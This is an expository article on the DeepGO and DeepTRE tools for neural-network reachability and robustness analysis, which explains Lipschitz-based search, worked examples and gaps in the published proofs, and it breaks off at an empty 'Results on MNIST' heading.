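# DeepGO and DeepTRE: Lipschitz-based reachability analysis and global robustness evaluation of neural networks

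## The reachability problem and what it can express

DeepGO and DeepTRE are programs that measure how much a trained neural network's output can change when its input changes. DeepGO takes a network and a set of inputs, such as every version of an image in which eight chosen pixels may have any brightness, and computes the output's lowest and highest values over that set. DeepTRE estimates how many pixels must change, on average over a set of test images, before an image classifier gives a wrong label.

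Wenjie Ruan and Marta Kwiatkowska of the University of Oxford built DeepGO with Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool. They presented it in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2018. It is unrelated to the program of the same name that predicts protein functions, described in *DeepGO* (Kulmanov, Khan and Hoehndorf, 2017). Ruan, Kwiatkowska and Huang built DeepTRE with Min Wu, Youcheng Sun and Daniel Kroening, also of Oxford, and the group presented it in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* at IJCAI in 2019. A preprint by Ruan and colleagues had described the tool in April 2018 under the name L0-TRE.

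### Adversarial examples, and proving that there are none

Both tools treat a classifier as a mathematical function. Its input is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel. Its output is a list of m confidences c₁, …, cₘ, one for each label, and the label with the highest confidence is the network's answer. The last layer is usually a softmax, which scales the confidences so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. DeepGO's main experiments use handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, so n is 196 and m is 10.

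Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could construct a nearly indistinguishable image that the network misclassified. They named these images adversarial examples. Random noise is a poor way to find them. On MNIST digits, changes chosen by an optimisation procedure, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, reduced accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

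A directed search therefore does much better than random testing, but it can only show that adversarial examples exist, not that there are none. When it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that image. If the search finds nothing, there may be no adversarial examples, or it may have stopped in the wrong place. Szegedy and colleagues were searching a function with many local minima, and they noted that their method only approximates the nearest misclassified image. In the DeepTRE paper, Ruan and colleagues make the same criticism of attack methods in general, since a failed attack does not show whether adversarial examples remain.

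A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a given set. It cannot test every input one by one, because letting just eight pixels vary across 256 brightness levels each gives about 18 quintillion images.

The verifiers of 2017 got around this by translating the network into constraints for a solver. They relied on the ReLU, a unit that passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Call the number arriving at the unit a and the number leaving it z. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give one standard encoding, which for a single unit comes to

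z ≥ a,  z ≥ 0,  z ≤ a + M·t,  z ≤ M·(1 − t),

where M is a very large constant and t is either 0 or 1. Setting t = 0 forces z = a, and setting t = 1 forces z = 0, so the four inequalities reproduce the unit exactly. The user writes such constraints for the whole network and adds one more, which states that some wrong label has the highest output. A solution is then an adversarial example, and a proof that no solution exists is a proof of safety.

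The problem is hard because each unit can be on or off, so k units can require 2ᵏ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that delays these choices as long as possible, and used it to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) introduced SHERLOCK, which alternates local search with solver calls and handled ReLU networks of up to 1,500 neurons.

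When Ruan and colleagues introduced DeepGO, they said that constraint-based verifiers accepted few types of layer, excluding sigmoid, max-pooling and softmax layers, and could handle only a few hundred neurons. But in the comparison near the end of the same paper, three of the five rival approaches also handle max pooling, and SHERLOCK handles thousands of neurons. The limit on layer types no longer applies. The verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2026 supports sigmoid, tanh and max pooling as well as Transformers, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

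### Lipschitz continuity

DeepGO needs no constraints for individual units. It needs a cap on how fast the output can change. A function w is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number K such that, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

|w(x₁) − w(x₂)| ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the distance between the inputs. K is a Lipschitz constant of w. Any larger number will serve too, though less usefully, and the smallest one that works is the best Lipschitz constant.

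Suppose that only one pixel may vary, that K = 2, and that the network's confidence is 0.90 when the pixel's value is 0.30. At a pixel value of 0.40, the confidence must be at least 0.90 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.70. It can drop below 0.50 only if the pixel moves by more than 0.20, so this single evaluation rules out a confidence below 0.50 for every pixel value from 0.10 to 0.50. A finite number of evaluations can therefore support a claim about an infinite set of inputs.

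Some continuous functions have no such K. An example is the square root on the interval from 0 to 1. Between 0 and 0.0001 its value rises by 0.01, a hundred times the change in the input, and the ratio grows without limit closer to 0. The usual layers of a classifier do have a K. Multiplying by a weight matrix W stretches distances by at most ‖W‖, the norm of the matrix. A ReLU never stretches them, and the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4. Ruan and colleagues credit Szegedy's group with the result for ReLU and max-pooling layers, and add proofs for sigmoid, tanh and softmax. When one layer feeds another, their constants multiply, so a layer with constant 3 followed by one with constant 0.5 has a combined constant of at most 1.5. A network built from such layers is therefore Lipschitz continuous whatever its depth, although a K that is both valid and small enough to be useful may not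 be known.

### The problem itself

The reachability problem has three ingredients: a network f, a set X′ of inputs, and a function o that turns the network's list of outputs into one number. The user may choose any o that is Lipschitz continuous. Write w(x) = o(f(x)) for the combined function. The task is to find the lowest and highest values of w over X′, up to an error tolerance ε. In the IJCAI paper, Ruan and colleagues define the answer as an interval [l, u] with

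min w − ε ≤ l ≤ min w + ε
max w − ε ≤ u ≤ max w + ε.

The definition uses the infimum and supremum. DeepGO works on boxes, in which each free pixel ranges over a closed interval, so a continuous function always attains both. If the true range is 0.20 to 0.90 and ε is 0.05, then the lower endpoint l must lie between 0.15 and 0.25, and the upper endpoint u between 0.85 and 0.95.

Both halves of each line are needed. In the May 2018 preprint, Ruan and colleagues required only that l be no more than ε below the true minimum and u no more than ε above the true maximum. Any interval inside the true range meets those conditions, so [0.50, 0.51] would have counted as a correct answer in the example just given. The two-sided version fixes this, and Zhang, Ruan and colleagues kept it when they extended the approach to recurrent networks in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*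 (2023).

For SHERLOCK, Dutta and colleagues instead require an interval that contains every possible output and overshoots the true range by no more than the tolerance. An interval that meets DeepGO's definition may fall short of the true range by up to ε at either end. Widening it to [l − ε, u + ε] guarantees that it contains the whole range.

The problem is called "reachability" because the network produces every value between the true minimum and the true maximum for some input in the box. The straight line between an input where w is lowest and one where it is highest stays inside the box, and w changes continuously along it, so w takes every value in between. This argument requires w to be continuous and the input set to be connected. If X′ consisted of two separate boxes, w could range from 0.1 to 0.2 on one and from 0.8 to 0.9 on the other, and no input would give 0.5.

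### Output range, safety and robustness

The choice of o determines what the reachability problem measures. The simplest choice is the confidence of a single label j, o(c₁, …, cₘ) = cⱼ, which gives that label's output range. In one MNIST experiment, Ruan and colleagues took an image of a 0 that their network DNN-1 classified with 99.95% confidence and let eight chosen pixels vary freely. DeepGO returned a range of 74.36% to 99.98%. The same method works on logits, the raw scores before the softmax, where the range was 7.007 to 13.403 and the original score was 11.806. DeepTRE relies on the minimum of this range, since at each step it searches for the sets of pixels that can lower the original label's confidence the most.

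X′ is safe if every input in it gets the same label as the original image. The output range of that label is sometimes enough to decide this. Confidences add up to 1, so if the confidence for label 0 never drops below 74.36%, no other label can exceed 25.64%. With the tolerance of 0.05 used in these experiments, the bounds become 69.36% and 30.64%, so the label still cannot change. Ruan and colleagues call this case guaranteed safe. "Reported safe" would be more accurate, because on the MNIST networks their published code estimates the Lipschitz constant during the search, and the verdict can be wrong if the estimate is too low.

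For another network, DNN-7, the confidence that an image of a 9 was a 9 ranged from 1.8% to 100%. At the minimum, the other nine labels share 98.2%, so at least one of them has more than 10% and the network must misclassify the image. It labelled the image an 8. This result does not depend on any Lipschitz constant, because it can be checked by running the network on the altered image.

Between these cases the range of one label decides nothing. A confidence of 40% is a clear win if the other nine labels have less than 7% each, and a loss if one of them has 55%. So for safety Ruan and colleagues choose a different o, the largest lead that any other label has over the original label j:

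o(c₁, …, cₘ) = max over i ≠ j of (cᵢ − cⱼ).

If the maximum of this function over X′ is below zero, no other label ever overtakes the original one. If it is above zero, the input where it occurs is an adversarial example, and by this measure the worst in the set. (In the published theorem the maximum runs over all labels, including j itself. Since cⱼ − cⱼ is 0, the result could then never be negative, and every safe network would sit exactly on the threshold. The condition i ≠ j is needed for the function to measure a margin.)

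The reachability problem can also express comparisons of robustness. Ruan and colleagues call the difference u − l the reachability diameter. Given two networks for the same task, they count the one with the smaller diameter over the same inputs as more robust, even if the architectures are quite different. The diameter can also be used to rank two sets of inputs for one network, which shows which parts of an image matter most to it. For the image of the 9, DNN-4 had the smallest diameter of the seven networks tested, with a range of 94.2% to 100%, while DNN-7's diameter was 98.2 percentage points. Across 20 images and four groups of eight pixels, DNN-5 and DNN-6 ranked as the most robust.

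A classifier with a small diameter can still be unsafe. If a two-label classifier's confidence in the right answer ranges from 48% to 52%, its diameter is only 4 points, but some inputs make it err. Another classifier whose confidence ranges from 60% to 100% has a diameter ten times as large and is never wrong. The diameter measures how much the output changes, while the safety function measures whether that change alters the label, so the safety function seems the better guide for deciding whether to trust a classification.

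### What the tolerance leaves undecided

Ruan and colleagues state the test for safety as u ≤ 0, where u is the computed maximum of the safety function. As stated, this test is correct only when ε is zero, because u can differ from the true maximum by up to ε in either direction. With ε = 0.05 and u = −0.03, for example, the true maximum could be −0.08, which would make the network safe, or 0.02, which would mean an adversarial example exists. The network is safe if u is below −ε and unsafe if u is above ε, but values in between are inconclusive.

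A smaller ε narrows this band but lengthens the search, and no positive ε removes it. The verdict is certain in advance only if the true maximum is more than 2ε away from zero, which agrees with the 2ε error bound that Ruan and colleagues give for the safety decision. At their setting of ε = 0.05, the margin must exceed 10 percentage points of confidence. Comparing the robustness of two networks requires a larger margin. The errors at the two ends of each diameter can add up to 2ε, so the order of the networks is certain only if their diameters differ by more than 4ε, or 20 points.

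Today's verifiers work with much finer tolerances and still run into the problem. Earlier rounds of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only approximately. Ladner and colleagues explain that one verifier could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output satisfies the specification only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

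## How DeepGO searches for the extremes, and when its bounds hold

DeepGO finds the minimum of w over a box by evaluating the network at selected inputs and using K to bound how low w can go between them. To find the maximum, it runs the same search on −w. Ruan and colleagues took the idea for the one-pixel version from a method that Piyavskii published in 1972. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) also credits Shubert, whose paper also appeared in 1972.

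### The search on one pixel

Suppose that DeepGO has evaluated w at a point y. By the Lipschitz condition, w(x) ≥ w(y) − K·|x − y| for every other x. On a graph, the right-hand side is a cone that peaks at the evaluated point and falls away on both sides with slope K. The function cannot pass below it. With several evaluated points there are several cones, and the highest of them at each x gives the best lower bound. The result is a sawtooth line under the function, with one tooth pointing down between each pair of neighbouring points. For neighbours p < q, the tip of the tooth lies at

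x = (p + q)/2 − (w(q) − w(p))/(2K),

and its height is

z = (w(p) + w(q))/2 − K·(q − p)/2.

The lowest tip is a lower bound l on the minimum, and the lowest value found so far is an upper bound u. DeepGO evaluates w at the position of the lowest tip, because the function could be lowest there. This splits the tooth into two shallower ones. DeepGO repeats these steps until u − l ≤ ε.

Take w(x) = |x − 0.3| on the interval from 0 to 1, with K = 2. The true minimum is 0, and the steepest slope is 1, so K is valid. The values at the two ends are 0.3 and 0.7, which puts the first tip at a height of −0.5 and at x = 0.4. With ε = 0.05, the search goes as follows:

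| Point evaluated | Value of w | Lower bound l | Upper bound u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.3 and 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.075 | 0.05 |
| 0.1875 | 0.1125 | −0.075 | 0.05 |
| 0.3125 | 0.0125 | −0.031 | 0.0125 |

The lower bound does not change after the evaluation at 0.25 because the evaluation at 0.4 left two equally deep teeth, and the search had removed only one. After seven evaluations the gap is 0.044, and the search stops.

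Ruan and colleagues give a proof that the two bounds always meet, but two of its steps do not follow. They show that l keeps rising and never exceeds the true minimum, and conclude that it converges to the minimum. But a rising sequence can converge to a value below its upper bound, as 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, ... stays below 2 but converges to 1. They also assume that the evaluated points eventually fill the whole interval. This fails in the example, because the teeth on either side of 0.55 end at 0.025, above the true minimum, so the search never evaluates another point to the right of 0.4, however small ε is.

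The conclusion is still correct if K is valid, because the evaluated points must stay a minimum distance apart. The tip of a tooth lies (w(p) − z)/K from p and (w(q) − z)/K from q. Until the search stops, both w(p) and w(q) are more than ε above the lowest tip, so each new point lies more than ε/K from every earlier one. An interval of length 1 can hold fewer than K/ε + 1 such points, so the example needs fewer than 41 evaluations.

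### Several pixels at once

For more than one pixel, DeepGO nests one search inside another. With two pixels, the outer search varies the first. Whenever it needs a value, for instance at a brightness of 0.4, it fixes the first pixel at 0.4 and runs a complete inner search over the second. The minimum of that inner search is the value that the outer search uses:

min over (x₁, x₂) of w(x₁, x₂) = min over x₁ of [ min over x₂ of w(x₁, x₂) ].

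The nested search works because the inner minimum, as a function of x₁, has the same Lipschitz constant as w. Eight pixels need eight levels of search, and the number of evaluations multiplies at each level. If every search takes ten evaluations, the total is 10⁸.

Certifying an optimum can take many evaluations even without nesting. Bachoc and colleagues point out that one evaluation is enough to find the optimum of a constant function of d inputs, but certifying it takes on the order of (K/ε)ᵈ evaluations. Any algorithm has to check a grid with a spacing of about ε/K, since a larger gap could contain an undetected dip. For eight pixels with K = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is about 26 billion evaluations. For a given K, the flattest functions therefore take the most evaluations to certify, and these include networks that barely react to the chosen pixels.

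Errors also build up across the levels. An inner search may return a value up to ε too high, and the outer search can add up to ε of its own. Ruan and colleagues show that the total grows only linearly, so n levels with the same tolerance can be off by nε. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) similarly shows that, in a single search, evaluation errors of up to α add at most 2α to the final error, provided that α is below a sixth of ε. For eight pixels and a tolerance of 0.05 at each level, DeepGO's total error could reach 0.40, and keeping it to 0.05 would require a tolerance of 0.00625 per level. Ruan and colleagues report ε = 0.05 for their eight-pixel experiments but don't specify whether it applies to each level or to the final answer.

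Ruan and colleagues also describe an adaptive variant, based on a 2016 paper by Gergel, Grishagin and Gergel. The plain version must finish each inner search before the outer one continues. The adaptive version keeps all the one-pixel searches open, and the next evaluation goes to the one with the most promising interval. This avoids unnecessary work on inner searches that soon turn out to be irrelevant. They state that the variant still converges, but they prove convergence only for the plain version.

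### Computing a valid constant

The bounds are guaranteed only if K is at least as large as the steepest slope of w in the box. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants always gives a valid K, but the product grows quickly with depth. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024. The product equals the steepest slope only if each layer stretches its input most in the direction that the previous layer has just stretched, and real layers rarely line up like that. Finding the smallest valid K is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the alternatives to multiplying the constants.

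*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) shows how loose the product can be. For a network of 30 layers with 128 units each, the product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the network's slope at the centre of the test region was 0.0015. One slope measurement cannot prove that K is small, but the certified bounds fell to about the same level when the region was shrunk. Even a moderate product can make DeepGO's search long. The paper also reports a product of 236 for a network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST. With that K and ε = 0.05, a search over one pixel could take more than 4,700 evaluations.

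The DeepGO paper also makes mistakes in its layer constants. For a sigmoid layer, the theorem in the IJCAI version gives ½‖W‖ and its proof gives ¼‖W‖. Both are valid, and Luo and colleagues confirm that 1/4 is the exact constant of the sigmoid itself. The softmax formula is wrong because it uses the layer's input scores, while the slope of a softmax output depends on the output confidences. For label i's own score, the slope is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If ten labels all have scores close to 0, the paper's formula gives a constant close to 0, but each confidence changes at a rate of 0.09 with respect to its own score. Luo and colleagues prove that the correct constant is 1/2.

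Self-attention, the central layer in Transformers, is an exception to Ruan and colleagues' claim that all known layers used in classification are Lipschitz continuous. It weights every part of the input by its products with the other parts. Because inputs multiply each other, the slope grows with their size, as it does for x². *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard version has no Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. However, DeepGO only searches boxes, which are closed and bounded. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove that self-attention has a Lipschitz constant on any such set, and that the constant grows at most like the square root of the number of parts in the input. A valid K therefore exists for a Transformer too, although it depends on the size of the box and may be large.

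Better certified constants now exist. Xu and Sivaranjani compute bounds that hold only within a ball around a chosen input, which can make them far smaller than a bound for all inputs. Their method processes one layer at a time, so its running time grows linearly with depth. On a version of the MNIST network trained for robustness, they could certify the label within a radius that was on average 6.14 times larger than with the product of norms. They cite DeepGO's kind of reachability analysis as one use for such bounds. Two obstacles remain to using them in DeepGO's own experiments. First, the method covers fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional ones, the type that Ruan and colleagues tested on MNIST, to future work. Second, a ball that covers every value of eight pixels has a radius of at least 1.41, but in the 30-layer test the tightest version's bounds dropped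 sharply only at a radius of 1/25. DeepGO would probably have to divide its box into many small pieces to benefit fully.

### Estimating the constant during the search

DeepGO offers a way to avoid computing K. After each evaluation it takes the steepest slope between neighbouring points and multiplies it by a factor η greater than 1:

K = η · max over j of |w(yⱼ) − w(yⱼ₋₁)| / |yⱼ − yⱼ₋₁|.

The slope between two points cannot exceed the smallest valid Lipschitz constant, so η provides the only safety margin. With η = 2, the estimate is too low whenever the steepest measured slope is less than half that constant.

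Ruan and colleagues write that this update "does not compromise the convergence" because the largest measured slope tends to the true maximum as the evaluations continue. But a real search may stop before the measured slope gets close to that maximum. Suppose that w equals 1 at 0, 0.5 and 1 but falls to 0.1 in a narrow dip near 0.25. If the search has evaluated only those three points, every measured slope is 0. The formula then gives K = 0, both teeth end at 1, and DeepGO reports a minimum of 1. Requiring K to be at least 0.1 would not help if the tolerance were 0.05, because the teeth would end at 0.975 and the search would still stop.

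Running the search forever does not always fix this, because the argument about the limit again assumes that the evaluated points fill the interval. Suppose the function is |x − 0.3| again, but with a narrow dip to −0.5 between 0.75 and 0.85, and η = 2. The search evaluates 0, 1 and 0.25, measures a slope of 1, and sets K = 2. A few steps later it evaluates a point near 0.60, and the lowest point of the tooth between there and 1 is 0.095. Near 0.3 there is always a tooth that reaches 0 or lower, so the search keeps evaluating points there and never enters the dip. Even with ε = 0 and unlimited time, it converges to 0 instead of −0.5.

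Lera and Sergeyev (2013), in *Acceleration of univariate global optimization algorithms working with Lipschitz functions*, had already given the missing condition for an almost identical rule. The search converges to the global minimum if, from some iteration onwards, the estimate is at least the true Lipschitz constant of the interval around the minimiser. Without this condition, their theorem guarantees only a local minimum, and only if the function has finitely many local minima. Ruan and colleagues thank Sergeyev in their code repository for help with the convergence analysis, but their paper does not include the condition.

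A more general theorem explains why the problem is hard to avoid. Serré, Kalogeratos and Vayatis (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization*, used the proof-checking language Lean to verify that a search finds the maximum of every Lipschitz function if and only if its points fill the domain for every such function. Such a search cannot skip any region, whereas Piyavskii's method can, because it only has to work for functions whose Lipschitz constant is below the given K.

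Other methods for an unknown K do meet this requirement, or raise their estimates until they must be large enough. AdaLIPO, from *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017), estimates K from points drawn at random over the whole domain, so its samples eventually reach every region. The search in *Every Call is Precious* (2025) multiplies its estimate by at least a fixed factor after every evaluation. Starting from 1 with a factor of 1.1, it would pass a true constant of 100 after about 50 evaluations. But a user who does not know the true constant cannot tell when either estimate is large enough. Bachoc and colleagues assume a known K and take their lower bound to suggest that no certified algorithm can adapt to an unknown one. This makes sense because any finite list of evaluations is compatible with a steeper dip between two of the points. To rule out such a dip, the user needs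 information about the network's weights as well as its outputs.

The same criticism applies to other sampled estimates. CLEVER, introduced by Weng and colleagues in 2018, measures slopes at random points near an input and uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest slope. Luo and colleagues describe its estimates as scalable and often tight, but without a formal certificate.

### What the MNIST study found

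Ruan and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks, DNN-1 to DNN-7, with between 5 and 19 layers and test accuracies of 95% to 99%. They used the shrunken MNIST images so that the deeper networks would tend to overfit. They picked 20 images at random, two for each digit, and hand-picked four groups of eight pixels, which they called features. Each analysis let the eight pixels of one feature take any brightness and kept the rest of the image fixed. They ran 560 analyses, one for each combination of network, image and feature.

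No network was safe for every image and feature. DNN-6 had the highest share of safe images, while DNN-1, DNN-2 and DNN-3 did worse. Changing the pixels in Feature-1 or Feature-2 led to errors more easily than changing those in the other two features, consistently across networks. On the image of a 9, with Feature-3 free to vary, DeepGO reported DNN-4 and DNN-6 as safe but found altered images that the other five networks labelled an 8.

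Ruan and colleagues concluded that networks with well-chosen layers are safer than very shallow or very deep ones. The evidence is thin because they trained only seven networks, which also differed in their types of layer. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of depth from that of dropout, normalisation or chance in training.

These runs were probably feasible only because K was estimated. At ten evaluations per pixel, the 560 minima alone would have taken 56 billion evaluations, or about 21 months at a millisecond each. With an estimated K, a nearly flat function produces small slopes and shallow teeth, so the search ends almost at once. But a real certificate requires the most evaluations when the function is nearly flat.

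The estimate of K puts only the "safe" verdicts in doubt, since they depend on inputs that DeepGO did not evaluate. Ruan and colleagues' description of DNN-1 as "guaranteed to be safe" on the image of a 0 is therefore too strong. They show the altered image that produced the minimum of 74.36%, so the confidence can fall that far. If the estimate of K was too low, the search may have missed an input where the confidence falls below 50%. Even with a valid K, a tolerance of 0.05 at each of the eight levels would allow a true minimum of 34.36%, and the network could then choose another label.

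Missed extremes always make the reported range too narrow, which makes networks look safer and more robust than they are. They could also change how the networks rank, because they would overstate the robustness of a network with narrow, steep dips in its output more than that of a network whose output changes gradually.

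## How DeepTRE measures robustness to changed pixels

DeepTRE looks for the fewest pixels that must change to alter an image's label. Any pixels may change, whereas DeepGO varies only those the user has chosen. DeepTRE measures change by the Hamming distance, the number of pixels in which two images differ. A changed pixel adds 1 to this distance whether it goes from black to white or becomes only slightly lighter.

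The maximum safe radius of an image is the largest number d such that the network gives every image within a Hamming distance of d the same label as the original. If changing a single pixel never changes the label but changing some pair of pixels does, the radius is 1. The original's label is the one the network assigns to it, whether or not that label is correct.

Ruan and colleagues chose this distance because they think it is a good proxy for physical attacks that cover a small part of an object, such as a sticker on a street sign. In the preprint, they add that people cope well with such changes, citing a study in which nearly all of the 349 participants still recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of the pixels distorted (44 pixels in an MNIST digit).

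The sticker argument is a hypothesis that none of the experiments tests. It supports conclusions about robustness better than conclusions about vulnerability. A network that withstands any three changed pixels also withstands every three-pixel sticker, but a real sticker would usually cover many more pixels. And if three scattered pixels cause an error, there may be no sticker that has the same effect.

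### Averages over a test set, and properties of all inputs

Ruan and colleagues define global robustness as the average maximum safe radius over a finite test set T₀. The formula they give is slightly different. For each image x₀ it takes the distance to the nearest image x with another label, and averages those distances:

R = (1/|T₀|) · Σ min { Hamming distance from x₀ to x : label(x) ≠ label(x₀) }.

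In the IJCAI version, the formula always gives one more than the safe radius. For example, if changing any one pixel is harmless but changing some pair is not, the safe radius is 1 and the formula gives 2. The formula matched the radius in Ruan and colleagues' preprint, where a ball of radius d contained only images with fewer than d changes. The IJCAI version also includes images with exactly d changes but keeps the old formula. Wu, who helped build DeepTRE, removes the mismatch in an Oxford thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), by defining the radius as the smallest distance to an error. The published results seem to follow this convention too.

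An average can hide fragile images. If changing one pixel is enough to change the classification for half the test images and the other half need 19, the average is 10. Ruan and colleagues write that global robustness aims to capture the worst case among a set of inputs, but an average doesn't capture it. Wu more carefully calls the average an empirical indication that gives no guarantee for a dataset.

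Other authors use "global robustness" for a property of every possible input. No useful classifier can meet the obvious requirement that any two sufficiently close inputs get the same label, because inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between two labels can be arbitrarily close together. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (2020) raises this objection to an earlier definition and describes DeepTRE's measure as an expected safe radius over a test set.

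The usual remedy is to exempt inputs about which the network is unsure. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) look for the smallest lead the network's chosen label must have over the other labels for a given kind of change never to alter the answer. One of their examples, a black 3-by-3 square in the centre of an MNIST image, is close to a sticker. For one convolutional network, their verifier found the exact lead above which this square can never turn a "2" into a "3". The result holds for all images, including meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen class DeepTRE among the sampling methods, which scale better but cannot establish such a threshold because an untested image might still fail.

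*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the property further by forbidding only cases where two nearby inputs get different labels and the network is confident about both. A high-confidence "dog" may become a low-confidence "cat", on the assumption that a person would review the low-confidence answer. The paper's tool handles networks with one layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, while the previous method for confidence-based robustness handled at most 15 ReLUs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also targets global robustness in this sense, as a relation between several runs of the same network. DeepTRE's larger MNIST network has tens of thousands of hidden units, but DeepTRE's results apply only to the images in the sample.

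### One round of the search

DeepTRE works in rounds. In round t it lets t pixels vary at once, starting with t = 1, and it considers every possible set of t pixels. For each pixel in the set it tries 1/ε brightness values, so ε = 0.25 means four values per pixel and 4ᵗ combinations per set. The numbers of altered images that it must test for one original are:

| t | Sets of pixels (28×28) | Altered images (28×28) | Altered images (14×14) |
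|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 3,136 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 4,910,976 | 305,760 |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 5,120,510,976 | 79,089,920 |

DeepTRE is designed to use a graphics processor (GPU), which can classify many images in parallel. It stacks all the altered versions of all the test images into a tensor, an array with more than two indices. It then unfolds the tensor into a matrix with one altered image per column, runs the network on the whole matrix, and folds the outputs back into a tensor. For each set of pixels, it records the lowest confidence in the original label and the altered image that produced it. DeepTRE ranks the sets by sensitivity, which is the drop from the original confidence to the lowest confidence.

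Ruan and colleagues count this as a single query of the network. But at t = 2, the matrix for one 28×28 image would hold about 3.9 billion numbers, or over 15 gigabytes at four bytes each. Their test machine had 16 gigabytes of memory, so in practice the query has to be split into batches.

DeepTRE uses the ranking to compute both bounds. For the lower bound, it checks the altered image from the top-ranked set. If that image still has the original label, DeepTRE declares all changes to t pixels safe and raises the lower bound to t. If the label has changed, the search for that image ends, because t changes can cause an error and the previous round declared t − 1 changes safe.

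To find an upper bound on the smallest number of changed pixels that causes an error, DeepTRE applies the changes from the top-ranked set, then adds those from the second set, the third and so on, until the label changes. The bound is the number of pixels altered by that point. Some of the changes may be unnecessary, so DeepTRE tries restoring pixels to their original values and keeps each restoration that leaves the label wrong. If five pixels together cause an error and changing the second is unnecessary, the bound falls from 5 to 4.

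The user can stop after any round. DeepTRE reports the midpoint of the two bounds as its estimate and half the gap between them as the possible error. For a test set, it averages the bounds over all images.

### Are the bounds guaranteed?

The upper bounds are sound, because each comes with an altered image that the network labels differently. Ruan and colleagues claim that the upper bound never rises from one round to the next. Their proof assumes that a set of pixels that causes a larger drop in confidence leads to an error with fewer changes, which need not be true. The program can easily ensure that the bound never rises by keeping the lowest one found so far.

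The lower bounds have a more serious problem. The proof, in the preprint's appendix, is by contradiction. Suppose that DeepTRE has classified t changes as safe, but some image with at most t changes has a different label. That image's changed pixels belong to some set of t pixels, and changing that set cannot reduce confidence more than changing the top-ranked set does. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked image must also have a different label, which would contradict DeepTRE's check.

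With two labels the conclusion is correct, since the label changes exactly when the original confidence falls below 0.5. With three it can fail. Suppose that the original confidences are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and that the search finds these two altered images:

| Altered image | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Drop for label 1 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From set A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Label 1 |
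| From set B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.35 | Label 2 |

Set A ranks first and keeps its label, so DeepTRE raises the lower bound, even though set B contains an adversarial example with the same number of changed pixels and DeepTRE has already run the network on it. As with DeepGO's output ranges, the confidence in one label does not always determine which label the network chooses.

DeepTRE could fix this with little extra computation. It could check the labels of all the altered images, whose outputs it has already computed, or rank the sets by how far the strongest other label is ahead of the original one, as in DeepGO's safety function. Without either change, the lower bound still holds on the grid whenever the lowest confidence found stays above 0.5.

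The second gap is between the grid and the values that it skips. The preprint includes a theorem that bounds this error by K times the distance from any point to the nearest grid point, where K is a Lipschitz constant of the network. With ε = 0.25, a pixel can be up to 0.125 from the nearest tested value if the four values are evenly placed. For t free pixels the lowest confidence could then be K × 0.125 × √t below the lowest one found. At K = 1 and t = 2 that is about 0.18, so a lowest confidence of 0.60 on the grid could hide a true value of 0.42. DeepTRE's label check leaves no margin for this, and no step of the algorithm computes K. (The theorem also needs an ordinary distance such as the Euclidean one. Wu notes that the Lipschitz inequality fails for the Hamming distance.)

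For digital images with 256 brightness levels, testing every level of every pixel in the first round avoids the grid error. This takes 784 × 256 = 200,704 evaluations per image and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. The same test in the second round would take about 20 billion evaluations per image.

Both gaps make networks look more robust than they are. They also affect what Ruan and colleagues call convergence. When the bounds meet, the adversarial example is real, but the claim that no smaller one exists depends on the lower bound.

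Neither the official proceedings page for the paper by Ruan and colleagues nor Oxford's repository lists a correction. Wu revisits the method in a thesis but repeats the disputed step, stating that if the most sensitive set of pixels cannot change the label, no other set can. Wu names the need for a known Lipschitz constant as the key potential limitation of the thesis's methods.

### Results on MNIST

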